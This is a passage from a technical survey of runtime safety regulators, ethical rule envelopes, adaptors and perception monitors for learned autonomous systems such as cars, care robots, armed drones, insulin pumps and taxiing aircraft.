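Suppose that someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute, but the second forbids one until the fourth. The researchers resolve this by shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm. However, the rule then protects the person's refusal for only one minute, even when there is no smoke. Giving the alarm priority would also resolve the conflict, and it would limit the person's autonomy less. The software can prove that the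 rules conflict, but people have to decide which value should take priority.

Using a second tool, the researchers found that the robot could never call for help if the person was unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. They therefore limited the ban to people who are responsive. The revised rule is easier to defend, but to enforce it the robot must recognise whether someone is responsive. The researchers suggest using deep learning for this, which would add another learned component.

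*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that looks for five kinds of defect: rules that nobody can trigger without breaking another rule, rules that conflict only in certain situations, redundant rules, rules that prevent the system from doing something it should do, and rules that still allow something harmful. Rules that conflict only in certain situations are easy to write by accident. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives another example, in which a duty to notify a caregiver conflicts with the user's privacy and autonomy. Checking whether the rules still allow harm requires a list of harmful outcomes, which may be incomplete, as with any envelope.

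De Sanctis and colleagues face the same problem in their definition of ethical behaviour. They call a state "ethics-respectful" if it triggers none of the rules. This assumes that the rules are complete, which they recognise may not hold. They report that the regulator enforced its rules effectively, with negligible delay, in simulation and on a real robot. However, the regulator relies on the robot's own task manager to carry out its instructions, so a fault in the task manager could prevent an intervention.

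### Two theorems about regulators

Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) claims to prove an "ethical regulator theorem", which lists nine properties as necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective and ethical. Six are for effectiveness: clear goals, true information, a sufficient variety of actions, the ability to predict their effects, the intelligence to choose among them, and influence over the system. The other three are ethical rules with clear priorities, protection against tampering, and enough transparency to prove afterwards that the regulator obeyed the rules.

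He argues that each property is necessary by asking whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it, and finds the answer obvious. He argues that the nine are sufficient because none of the systems he has considered relies on anything else. He accepts that a single counterexample would refute the sufficiency claim, in which case he would add the missing property to the list.

Ashby does not define the nine properties precisely enough to prove this as a mathematical theorem, so his list is more useful as a checklist. For each property, an evaluator asks how the system could fail, how to improve it and whether it is adequate, for 27 questions in all. Ashby uses "ethical" to mean obeying the rules of the society in question. He accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey unjust laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, so a system could pass every check and still enforce the wrong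 envelope.

His requirement for prediction comes from an older result that does have a mathematical proof. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, use "regulator" for anything that chooses actions to control a system. (This Ashby is the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby.) The system is in state *s* with probability *p*(*s*), the regulator chooses action *r* with probability *p*(*r*|*s*), and the two together determine an outcome *z*. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

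*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always chooses the same action in the same state, so its actions are a function of the system's states.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes chooses between two actions in the same state, and that they lead to different outcomes.
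2. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common makes the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy. The regulator was therefore not optimal, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
3. The regulator can then use just one of those actions in each state without changing the entropy. This gives a function from states to actions.

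*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that responds to outdoor temperature. Suppose that heating raises a room from 10°C to 20°C on a cold day and from 20°C to 30°C on a mild day. A thermostat that heats only on cold days keeps the room at 20°C, so the entropy of the room's temperature is zero. Its "model" of the weather is just the rule to heat on cold days and stay off on mild ones.

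That is much less than most people mean by a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* argues that the claim in the original paper's title is false if making a model means reconstructing how a system works. On this account, the proof shows that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the system's state and then chosen an action, whether or not it does so internally. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers have built many artificial systems that perform tasks without any apparent model, and offer a replacement theorem.

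A more basic problem with applying the 1970 theorem to safety or ethics is that low entropy means outcomes are predictable, whether or not they are good. In the braking example from earlier sections, a regulator that made every car hit the obstacle would score as well as one that made every car stop. The theorem also lets the regulator's choice depend on the true state of the system, which is what premise 3 has to establish.

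### Can ethics be specified?

Mick Ashby argues that machines do not need to resolve ethical dilemmas, because lawmakers can resolve them in advance and write the answers as unambiguous rules. A self-driving car would load a different set of rules whenever it crossed a border. For example, an Indian rule might require it to hit a dog rather than a cow if it could not avoid both.

The main difficulty is that many laws depend on judgement. The principle of proportionality requires that the harm an attack causes be reasonable given the importance of the objective. Brutzman and colleagues call these considerations vaguely defined and hard to quantify. Arkin's governor can apply the principle only because people have already rated the target's importance and decided how much damage each rating allows. If they had rated the target's necessity as 1 instead of 2, the governor would have rejected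 the bomb's release position because of the taxi. The governor's calculation is rigorous, but people make the moral judgement when they choose the rating, and whoever chose this one did not know that the taxi would be there.

People who make such judgements in advance have time to think and consult lawyers, and others can examine their decision afterwards. But they must decide without knowing the details of the case, and proportionality often depends on those details.

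People also disagree about which rules to encode. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not agree on what a system should do, and that nobody knows how to tell when a set of rules is sufficient. They propose abandoning a project if the people involved cannot agree, and would count that as a success. This is sensible for a care robot that nobody urgently needs, but a company or an army may continue its project if it expects its rivals to continue theirs.

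The case for encoding an ethical rule is strongest when it is a prohibition, the system can measure whether it applies, and doing nothing is acceptable. A ban on entering a charted marine reserve meets all three conditions. Arkin's governor partly meets them, because it can withhold fire in uncertain cases, although doing so may endanger soldiers who need its protection. The care robot has no acceptable default, because someone may die if it doesn't call an ambulance, and calling one against a person's wishes overrides their right to decide.

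## Adaptors: changing behaviour after experience, within limits

The ethical governor evaluates each attack using estimates made beforehand. If an attack kills more people than estimated, the governor has no mechanism for becoming more cautious the next time. An adaptor can make that change. Premise 6 of the safety argument requires premises 1 to 5 to remain true after every such change, and how hard this is to show depends on what the adaptor changes.

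### What an adaptor can change

Suppose passengers complain about sharp stops in the car from the braking example. An adaptor could retrain the learned component to brake earlier. It could move the regulator's threshold so that the regulator intervenes further from the obstacle. Or it could change the envelope by adding a rule that limits how hard the car may brake.

| What changes | How the change could break the safety argument | Premises at risk |
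|---|---|---|
| Learned component | The new version exceeds a limit that the proof assumed, or causes harms that the envelope omits | 5 and 1 |
| Regulator's threshold | A looser threshold triggers the fallback too late, or leaves too little room for sensor errors and delays | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Envelope | A looser envelope permits harm, and a tighter one may leave no permitted response | 1 and 2 |

Retraining can remove safe behaviour that the regulator doesn't enforce, even though it looks like the safest of these changes because the regulator should work whatever the learned component proposes. Suppose the envelope covers only collisions, and the old network happened to keep out of the way of fire engines. Retraining could remove that behaviour without ever triggering the regulator. Premise 1 was already false before retraining, but the old network's behaviour had hidden this.

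### The ethical adaptor

Arkin's ethical adaptor further restricts what a robot may do during a mission by taking weapons away from it. The adaptor keeps a running total called guilt. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner stress in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that this is only a number that changes the robot's behaviour, and that the robot does not feel guilty as a person might.

The adaptor works as follows:

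1. Before an attack, the governor estimates the civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings.
2. After the attack, the robot estimates the actual harm from its own sensors, reports from people on the ground and other intelligence.
3. If any kind of harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, the adaptor adds to the guilt value. Criticism from an operator can also raise it.
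4. When the value passes the threshold for a class of weapons, the adaptor disables that class for the rest of the mission. The most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds, so the robot loses them first.
5. At the maximum value, the adaptor disables every weapon. The robot can stay in the field for tasks such as reconnaissance.

The amount added after an attack is

*a*(*β* − *θ*),

where *β* is a weighted sum of the harms plus any contribution from the operator, and *θ* is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm adds less guilt on a more important mission.

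In the simulated scenario, an unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrolled two zones. The military necessity was medium and the maximum guilt was 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit in the first zone after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that two civilians had died, and the helicopter detected serious damage to a nearby building.

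Each civilian death had a weight of 1. Underestimating civilian casualties by one level added 50, and underestimating structural damage by one level added 25. With *θ* in effect zero, the attack added

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75.

This exceeded the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them. The helicopter attacked its next target with missiles and again killed more civilians than it had predicted. The guilt value reached 100, and the adaptor disabled all remaining weapons.

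The guilt value never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. If it faded with time, the robot could use its bombs again before anyone knew why its estimate was wrong. Arkin and colleagues therefore leave lowering the value to a review after the mission. They argue that it is better for the system to become less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or differ from what it predicted. They also suggest that the review could add new prohibitions to the governor's rules, but they had not implemented this step.

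The weights and other figures are arbitrary, chosen to demonstrate the idea, but they matter a great deal. If every attack caused the same unexpected harm as the first, the robot would lose all its weapons after two attacks on a low- or medium-necessity mission and after three on a high-necessity one.

The weight for friendly casualties was infinite, so that a single one would disable every weapon. The calculation above had none, so their term was 0 × ∞. In standard computer arithmetic this product is "not a number", and any test of whether it exceeds a threshold is false. A programmer who copied the formula literally would have built an adaptor that never disabled anything. The demonstration evidently avoided this, but a separate rule for friendly casualties would be safer.

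A more serious limitation is that the robot's self-assessment adds guilt only when the harm exceeds the governor's prediction. If the governor predicts ten civilian deaths, permits the attack and ten civilians die, the assessment adds none. The adaptor can therefore compensate for a governor that underestimates harm, but it can't correct one whose rules permit too much. In that case, only an operator's criticism would raise the guilt value. The adaptor also depends on someone discovering the harm. In the scenario, people on the ground found the two bodies, but a robot working alone might have recorded the attack as a success.

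### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, the learned component stayed off after a failure until a person re-enabled it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) instead retrain the network while the fallback is in control.

The regulator switches to the fallback when the network proposes an action that would take the system out of the recoverable set *R* within one time step. The system never carries out that action, but the adaptor stores it as a training example with a large penalty. While the real system follows the fallback, the network runs in "shadow mode". At every step the network proposes an action, the adaptor simulates its effect, and reinforcement learning uses the result to update the network.

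Before returning control, the regulator can wait until the system is well inside *T*, as in other Simplex designs. Phan and colleagues also propose simulating the retrained network for a number of steps and returning control only if it would not trigger the regulator in that time. The system stays safe even if this prediction is wrong, because the regulator still checks every action.

The penalty seems important. A regulator could instead replace each unsafe action during training and teach the network from the replacement. Phan and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated pendulum. They used two learning algorithms and trained each network for a million time steps. They tested the networks from 1,000 random starting positions, ending a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action.

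| Training method | Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | Average length of run (maximum 500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace unsafe actions with the fallback's | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 15 steps |
| Penalise unsafe actions | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |

The results were the same for both algorithms, and they fit Alshiekh and colleagues' warning about rewarding an agent for its shield's corrections. However, the penalised method also ended each training run after an unsafe proposal, while the other method continued the run using the fallback's actions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the penalty.

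The next test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned to a safe heading and drove on slowly enough to be able to stop again. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the adaptor about 71,000 opportunities to update the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its regulator before and after retraining, using the same 1,000 starting positions. The network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and it reached the target in 865 runs before and 970 after. Continuing the original training for another three million samples helped less, probably because those samples were not concentrated on situations where the network had been failing.

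The network did not improve steadily. After 20,000 updates, it made fewer unsafe proposals than at the start, but it ran out of time before reaching the target in 49 runs, up from 35. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the rover would perform somewhere new.

The last test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and a pump cannot take insulin back out, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. Of the first 400 runs, 250 triggered the fallback, and none of the following 9,600 did. Since retraining happens only under the fallback, the network did not change during those 9,600 runs. We can therefore be 95% confident that it would trigger the fallback in less than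 about 0.03% of runs with simulated patients like these.

A real patient may respond to insulin differently from the model. Because the adaptor also uses the model to judge the network's proposals, a wrong model would cause errors in both the regulator and the retraining. The envelope is also incomplete. The researchers give 4 to 11 mmol/L as the safe range for blood glucose, but their recoverable set accounts only for the lower limit. Keeping the pump off for too long would satisfy this envelope even as the patient's glucose rose above 11 mmol/L.

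### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An adaptor can adjust the regulator's safety margin based on how accurate its past predictions were, without retraining the network. Several methods from 2026 do this with conformal prediction, which calculates a margin from past errors. Suppose a regulator has made 99 predictions of the distance to spare and recorded the error in each. If it uses the 95th smallest error as its margin, the next error has at most a 5% chance of being larger. This holds for any error distribution, provided the new error comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

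Adaptation tends to break that condition. A new controller takes the system into different states, where the errors may be larger, so a margin based on the old controller's data is no longer guaranteed to hold. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) address this problem by changing the controller in steps and limiting how much each step may shift the data.

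Another approach, adaptive conformal inference, lets the margin follow the errors as they arrive. Let *α* be the fraction of errors that may exceed the margin in the long run. The regulator sets its margin so that a fraction *δ* of past errors exceed it, and after each prediction it updates

*δ* ← *δ* + *γ*(*α* − *e*),

where *e* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.01, every such miss lowers *δ* by 0.0095, which widens the margin. Every accurate prediction raises *δ* by 0.0005, so it takes 19 of them to undo one miss. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply adaptive conformal inference to a learned safety filter, whose switching threshold would otherwise be fixed.

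The basic rule reacts the same way to harmless and disastrous misses. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They replace *e* with *e*(1 + *βc*), where *c* measures, from 0 to 1, how badly the system broke its constraint, and *β* sets how much severity counts. If *β* is 10, a miss with a severity of 0.5 lowers *δ* by 0.0595, and the regulator needs 119 accurate predictions to return to its earlier margin. In their experiments, this led to less frequent and less severe violations than the standard rule.

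These guarantees are weaker than a proof that the system stays in its envelope. They limit how frequent and severe violations are on average over a long period. Wu and colleagues accept occasional violations because strict safety is often unattainable when the system's behaviour is unknown. A regulator that makes ten predictions a second could miss 1,800 times an hour and still meet a 5% target. Most of those misses may happen when the system is far from the edge of its envelope, but the average does not rule out a fatal one. An adaptive margin is therefore better suited to a system that can survive a brief violation, such as a building that gets slightly too warm, than to serving as the only protection against a car crash.

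Conformal prediction can also help a regulator decide how long to wait. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) studied a simulated spacecraft whose controller identifies faulty actuators during flight and compensates for them. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults. But a regulator that switched to a safe mode and stayed there could interrupt the controller before it had adapted, preventing recoveries that would have succeeded.

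Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline, which is also the subject of a June 2026 companion paper, *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates for Runtime Assurance of Adapting Controllers*. The regulator lets the controller adapt for as long as recoveries normally take, and intervenes if the controller has still not recovered. In principle, 99 recorded recovery times would be enough to set a deadline that at most 5% of similar recoveries would miss. With such a certificate, the adaptive controller remained in control 94.5% of the time, and the regulator still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

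The deadline reflects how long successful recoveries take, not how long the system can safely wait. A spacecraft far from any obstacle may have minutes, but the car in the braking example travels 20 m every second. The regulator therefore also has to intervene before the system leaves *R*, even if the deadline has not passed. The statistical guarantee is also limited to faults like those in the recorded data. On faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered only 57–67% of the time. Training it on four times as much data from within the original range made the results worse, while widening the range of faults helped.

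### When tightening is dangerous

One rule lets an adaptor tighten limits freely but requires human approval to loosen them, because loosening a limit can be dangerous. Arkin's adaptor follows this rule within a mission. The rule works if the system can always respond by doing nothing and doing nothing is harmless.

The car has no such response. Suppose that it is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from the obstacle, when the adaptor responds to the passengers' complaints by limiting all braking to 2 m/s². With its original brakes, the car could stop in 40 m. Under the new limit it needs

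20²/(2 × 2) = 100 m,

so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 2 × 45) ≈ 14.8 m/s even if it brakes as hard as the limit allows. The adaptor has made the rules stricter and a crash unavoidable.

Moving the threshold to 50 m would have been much less risky, because the fallback would take over at once, while it could still stop the car. The comfort limit is dangerous because it weakens the fallback and so shrinks *R*. The simplest solution is to apply the limit only to the learned component, so that the car brakes gently in normal driving and the regulator can still use the full 5 m/s² in an emergency. Al-Eryani makes a similar point about the controllers of a radio network, where the fallback must be able to act more strongly than the learned component, or it "cannot undo what that policy did".

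Tightening the definition of harm can also cause trouble, because it can leave the regulator with no permitted action. If a new rule requires the car to stop at least 10 m from any obstacle, a car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to comply. At 45 m it can still avoid a collision, but every available action breaks the new rule. The regulator may then crash, freeze or do something its designers never tested. The adaptive margins described above could lead to the same situation. After six misses in a row from a starting *δ* of 0.05, the basic rule would push *δ* below zero, and the method of Wu and colleagues would then use the largest possible error as its margin. If that were 10 m, a car 45 m from an obstacle would have no permitted action, since full braking would leave only 5 m.

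An adaptor should therefore treat a new restriction as a change that could break premise 2, and check it before it takes effect:

1. Recalculate *R* with the restriction in place, including any effect on the fallback.
2. Move the threshold so that the trigger set *T* still lies inside the new *R*.
3. Wait until the system is inside the new *T* before activating the restriction.

In the example, if the comfort limit also had to apply to the fallback, the regulator would need to switch at about 105 m instead of 43.2 m. An adaptor that made this check would not impose the limit at 45 m, but could impose it on an open road or once the car had stopped.

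Restrictions also need checking in combination. A ban on changing lanes and a limit on braking may each be safe alone, because the car can still rely on the other manoeuvre, but they may be unsafe together. Ten restrictions that an adaptor can turn on separately have 1,024 possible combinations.

The same test can justify loosening a limit. Berrueta and colleagues use a recovery controller to protect a tube of states around a reference path. They enlarge the tube offline in steps, accepting only steps that preserve its certification. Their guarantee holds only while a certified switch to the recovery controller remains available. For an adaptor, keeping such a switch available is a better rule than allowing changes in only one direction.

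Ethical restrictions need this check most when inaction can cause harm. If a care robot calls an ambulance unnecessarily and its adaptor responds by requiring stronger evidence of an emergency, the next person to collapse may wait longer for help. Arkin's adaptor carries a similar risk when soldiers depend on the robot for protection.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Public authorities have a version of the same problem when manufacturers want to update medical devices that contain learned components. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a range of future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long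 as it follows the plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this at the end of 2022.

The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, appeared in final form in December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the changes, specific enough for the FDA to assess them, which must keep the device within its intended use;
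- a protocol for making them, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect.

If a new version fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those engineers make by hand, so in principle a plan could authorise an adaptor.

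An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the guidance existed, with a predetermined change control plan for later modifications. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol that identifies how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the protocol must specify the measurements, analysis and acceptance criteria in advance.

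Such a plan supports premise 6 with a procedure that people have examined before anything changes. It is slower than an adaptor that reacts within a mission, but it can cover changes towards either more or less caution, since the new version must pass the same tests in both cases.

If tests compare each update only with the previous version, small losses can add up. Suppose a device detects 95% of cases of a disease, and the plan accepts any update whose detection rate is at most half a percentage point lower than the previous version's. Twenty updates could each pass and together reduce detection to 85%. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this. The manufacturer would also need fresh test data from time to time, because software that engineers repeatedly adjust to pass the same test may improve on the test without improving for patients.

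## What the regulator can know about the situation

Premise 3 requires the regulator to have information accurate enough to tell when a safe response is necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its regulator uses no learned components, like the aircraft in its block of airspace. They call it "unassuredly guarded" if the regulator depends on learned perception, as a self-driving car's usually does.

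In the braking example, if the perception network misses the obstacle, nothing triggers the regulator. If the network overestimates every distance by 15 m, a regulator set to switch at 43.2 m switches when the obstacle is only 28.2 m away. The car then hits the obstacle at 10.9 m/s, even though the switching rule and the fallback controller both work as designed.

A regulator can avoid learned perception by using a cruder picture of the road. Many cars already have an automatic emergency brake that reacts to obstacles ahead. However, forward collisions are only one of many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Some engineers reply that the cause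 hardly matters in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. That makes it easier to choose a response, but the regulator still has to detect the danger.

### Four remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to combine sensors or perception systems that work differently, hoping they will not fail together. If each of two systems misses a hazard once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and demonstrating independence would take an infeasible amount of testing. If a tenth of each system's failures come from situations where both fail, they fail together once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent.

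Software must also combine the sensors' results correctly. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, then classified her variously as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 112 m in 5.6 seconds, nearly three times its stopping distance in the braking example. Better methods of combining sensor results now exist, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them.

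Defence in depth stacks several layers of protection. Nuclear power stations often place a limitation system between the operating controls and the emergency shutdown system, to correct problems before they require a shutdown. A car could have a learned driving system, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency brake. If the driving system classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the safety system could change lanes early enough to avoid an abrupt stop by the emergency brake. The safety system only needs to make emergency braking rare, so modest evidence that it does so is enough. But this holds only if the emergency brake can handle every hazard the other layers miss. If the brake detects only obstacles ahead, the car has no assured protection against a collision from the side.

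Another remedy is to have the learned component produce something that conventional software can check. A simulator can test a proposed design or schedule, whatever method produced it. A system that refuses a loan could state that it would have approved the application if the applicant earned $5,000 more, and a separate program could compare this explanation with the lender's policy. The loan check assumes that the program has a correct version of the policy and that the explanation accurately reflects the system's decision, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such counterfactual explanations are open to manipulation. The remedy helps less with driving, because software can easily check that a planned path stays on a mapped road, but it needs the locations of pedestrians to check that the path avoids them.

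Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the operational design domain into very small parts, or "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple regulator. In traffic, the regulator might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to cover a greater distance ahead, and control the car's speed. A detector would identify the current micro-ODD and select the matching regulator.

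This assumes that each regulator covers the hazards of its own domain and that the detector chooses correctly. Suppose the traffic regulator can detect obstacles only up to 60 m away, and the detector wrongly selects it for a car travelling at 30 m/s on a highway. The car needs 90 m to stop, so it hits a stationary obstacle at 17.3 m/s. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that it may not need learning. That is plausible if the detector can tell domains apart using speed and a road map, but less so if it has to recognize fog or glare.

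### Monitors for learned perception

If the regulator has to use learned perception, engineers can add a monitor that looks for signs that the perception is wrong. The monitor cannot compare the network's output with the truth, because the truth is unavailable while the system is running. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the substitutes for that comparison.

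Some monitors check for inputs unlike the training data. A common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images usually reconstructs unusual ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Other monitors record which neurons are active during training and check for new activation patterns.

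Ferreira and colleagues object that unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested an autoencoder-based monitor on a network that classified small photographs, some with altered brightness. The monitor caught 57% of the network's errors but also rejected 45% of its correct answers. The researchers had not tried to build the best possible monitor, but the result shows that the link between unfamiliarity and error can be weak.

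Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network's answer is. The confidence scores that classifiers normally produce are a poor guide, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. A popular alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times with different neurons randomly switched off, and the monitor treats the result as uncertain if the answers vary widely. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, while faster approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies uncertainty estimates to a system that works out an aircraft's position from runway images.

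A monitor can also check whether successive outputs are consistent. Real objects do not repeatedly appear and disappear, so a flickering detection suggests an error. Such a check could have raised an alarm about the changing classifications in the Uber accident. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more general version in which the system predicts what its sensors should detect next and investigates any large discrepancy. If a vehicle ahead vanishes, for example, the system might infer that another vehicle is hiding it and change lanes as a precaution.

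Consistency checks miss errors that persist. If a perception system cannot detect white lorries against clouds, it will predict a road without them, and its sensors will seem to confirm the prediction. A separate lidar could reveal the lorry because it measures shape and distance instead of colour. Ferreira and colleagues consider such cross-checks very powerful for locating objects, but a simple sensor cannot help with purely semantic questions, such as what a road sign means.

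None of these signals shows how dangerous an error would be. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor to predict the level of risk directly. Their example is a network that reads road signs:

1. They degrade ordinary images with different amounts of haze and blur. For haze, each pixel becomes (1 − *ε*) times its original colour plus *ε* times the colour of the haze, where *ε* runs from 0 to 1.
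2. They measure the network's accuracy at each combination of haze and blur.
3. They label each combination by the response it requires. The car drives normally if accuracy is above 70%, slows down if it is between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person below 40%.
4. They train a second network to predict the label from a single image.

The thresholds are illustrative, and real ones would need to be much stricter, because a car driving normally at 71% accuracy would misread 29% of signs. A monitor like this can respond to fog and rain together without identifying either, but only if its developers simulated something similar. The monitor is also a learned component, so it needs its own safety evidence.

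### Measuring a monitor

A monitor that always stops the car would prevent most collisions, but the car could not be used. Guerin and colleagues therefore propose three measures of a monitor's performance. Safety gain is the harm the monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost when the monitor intervenes.

Researchers tested a monitor for a simulated car whose emergency brake relied on a learned pedestrian detector. In each of 53 simulations, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers degraded the images with faults such as smoke, rain or missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. They scored the monitor twice, once against the detector's errors and once against what happened to the car.

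| Measure | What it compares | Scored by detection errors | Scored by accidents and driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | harm without the monitor, minus harm with it | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Residual hazard | harm with the monitor, minus harm with perfect perception | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Availability cost | useful operation without the monitor, minus useful operation with it | 6.5% | 80% |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total harm caused by faulty perception. By the first method of scoring, the detector made errors in 24.7% of images and the monitor caught about three quarters of them, with few false alarms. By the second, accidents occurred in 15% of the simulations without the monitor, or about eight of the 53, and the monitor prevented half of them. Its coverage, the share of hazardous situations caused by the learned component that the regulator detects and averts, was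 therefore

7.5/(7.5 + 7.5) = 50%.

The loss of availability rose so much because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation. Each simulation had 220 time steps, so a monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would have only a 0.99²²⁰ ≈ 11% chance of finishing without one. The simulation assumed that the car could stop instantly, so a real car with the same monitor would probably have more accidents.

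False alarms can also cause harm. In another test by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, perhaps over a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored by the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when scored by where the drone would land.

### The taxiing aircraft

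Several research teams have studied aircraft that use a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes Boeing's TaxiNet, in which the network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the line. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar network with about 100 layers and over two million adjustable parameters. This network sends its estimates to a conventional steering controller.

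It is hard to guess which details of an image will mislead such a network. The TaxiNet researchers found that adding a tyre mark to the simulated runway had a negligible effect, so they left it out of later experiments. But *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that in one case a runway marking caused the aircraft to leave the runway. When the researchers covered the marking, the aircraft taxied successfully. They traced other failures to the camera's position on the right wing, which gives a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds that light, weather and camera imperfections can produce images unlike those in the training set.

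Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a test of a regulator against a defect of this kind. A team at Collins Aerospace, working with a Boeing taxiing system, deliberately used a network trained only on images taken in the morning and ran it at four in the afternoon. The team then added four monitors:

- The GPS monitor calculates the distance from the centreline by adding up measured velocities over time. The system prefers this estimate.
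- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional image processing. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor works from measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It takes over when the other two are unavailable.
- The confidence monitor assesses whether the current image resembles the training data. The system uses it to decide when to resume normal operation after slowing or stopping.

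The regulator can issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. It chooses between them based on the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop if it braked. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

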